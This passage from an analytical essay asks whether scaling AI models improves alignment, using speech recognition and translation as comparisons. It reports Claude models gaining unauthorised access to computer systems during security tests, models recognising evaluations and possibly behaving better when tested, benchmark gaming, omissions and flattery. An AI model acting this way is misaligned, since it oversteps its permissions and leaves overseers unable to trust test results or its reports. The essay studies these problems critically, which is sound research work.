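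The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change any conclusions. If they are right about why the risk is low, scaling makes the model less safe, because a larger model is likely to have fewer of the limits that now keep it from doing serious harm. In speech recognition, by contrast, greater capability fixed mishearing.

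### The case against the analogy

The most obvious difference is that a recogniser can learn from correct transcripts, while there is often no such reference for honesty, so the success of speech recognition is poor evidence that honesty will improve in the same way. This objection weakens the optimistic forecast more than the pessimistic one.

Even in translation, some tasks have no single right answer, such as choosing a doctor's gender when the source text doesn't specify it. Developers of general models face similar decisions about how much a model should hedge and when it should disagree with a user, and adding parameters won't settle them.

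Recognisers also pursue no goals, so when Whisper invents a sentence, it does not do so to complete a task. General models now work as agents, and some have taken harmful actions to complete theirs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blamed poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

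The speech record does not help estimate how common misaligned behaviour will be or how scale will affect it. The harms also differ, because a recogniser that invents a sentence does roughly the same damage whether it has 1 billion or 10 billion parameters, while an agent with a given flaw can do more damage if it is better at planning and using computers.

General models also have an advantage because they can follow instructions. A CTC model can't follow a request to leave unclear words blank. OpenAI found that adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions by the GPT-6.2 models. Instructions are not always enough, as DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays show, but they take far fewer resources than retraining.

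Post-training can also correct behaviour directly. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to how it graded the model's work in reinforcement learning. In translation, instruction tuning greatly improved one LLM's handling of references to women, while its accuracy for men fell by a smaller amount.

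The success of post-training is a strong objection to the view that alignment failures will be hard to fix, but a weaker one to the four-step argument, because changing the data and the grading is the kind of separate work recommended in that argument. It would count against the argument only if scale alone had produced the same improvement.

### When nobody knows the right answer

The lack of a reference also makes failures harder to find. Researchers could prove that Whisper had invented a recipe because they could listen to the recording. If a model writes a long analysis that its user could not have produced, there may be nobody who can check every claim. Larger speech models already produce fabrications that read more naturally, and a similar change in general models would make checking harder.

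As with fabricated transcripts, unnoticed failures may become more common while the number of known failures falls, if a newer model's mistakes are harder to spot. Without a correct answer to compare with, a developer could not tell this from real progress.

Hägele and colleagues had the same difficulty. They could calculate bias, meaning a consistent difference from the right answer, only for tasks with a known answer. For open-ended safety questions, they measured how much the responses varied but not whether the responses were consistently wrong, which repeated runs won't reveal.

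Testers can set up tasks where they know the correct answer, which they often can't know in ordinary use. If a tester removes a file before giving a model its task, the tester knows that an honest report should mention that the file is missing. Researchers did something similar when they gave Whisper recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript was blank. Such tests are probably the best reply to the claim that nobody can measure honesty.

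A model may behave differently in alignment tests than in real work. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and found that it often recognised when it was being tested. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt in March about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A speech recogniser has no comparable ability to recognise a benchmark recording and behave better on it, although its developers can still overfit to the benchmark.

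*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. If it has, these scores have the same problem as the automatic scores in the translation competition, except that no human evaluators could reliably correct the ranking.

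None of this shows that current models have serious hidden failures. Without good tests, nobody can tell whether a failure is common, rare or absent. The reply refutes only the view that good scores, or the absence of known incidents, prove that scale has solved the problem.

### What remains of the argument

The speech and translation record does not support a general law that scale leaves alignment unchanged. Some failures shrank even though training did not specifically penalise them, and people tend to prefer the answers of more capable models. The record also does not support the hope that dishonesty will fade just because transcription errors did, since developers trained recognisers to transcribe accurately.

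There is better support for the narrower claim that developers should not expect growth to remove errors that training or testing favours. Kalai and colleagues give a clear reason to think this applies to guessing, and the preferences of human raters suggest it applies to flattery. Most of the evidence for both comes from language models. Speech and translation systems add independent examples of the same mechanism, but they can't show how strong it is in a general model.

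The evidence supports measuring safety properties separately more strongly than it supports any particular fix. Ren and colleagues could not reliably predict which safety properties would follow capability, and GPT-6.2 improved on one while getting worse on another. A company that tracks only general performance or a single alignment score could miss such a decline, even if most properties improve with scale.

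How long developers can safely wait also depends on the system. A hospital that puts off replacing a mediocre recogniser for a year gets another year of mediocre transcripts. With agents, delay may do more harm, because each new model is more capable and so can do more damage through whatever flaws remain. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety, which suggests they accept some of this reasoning.
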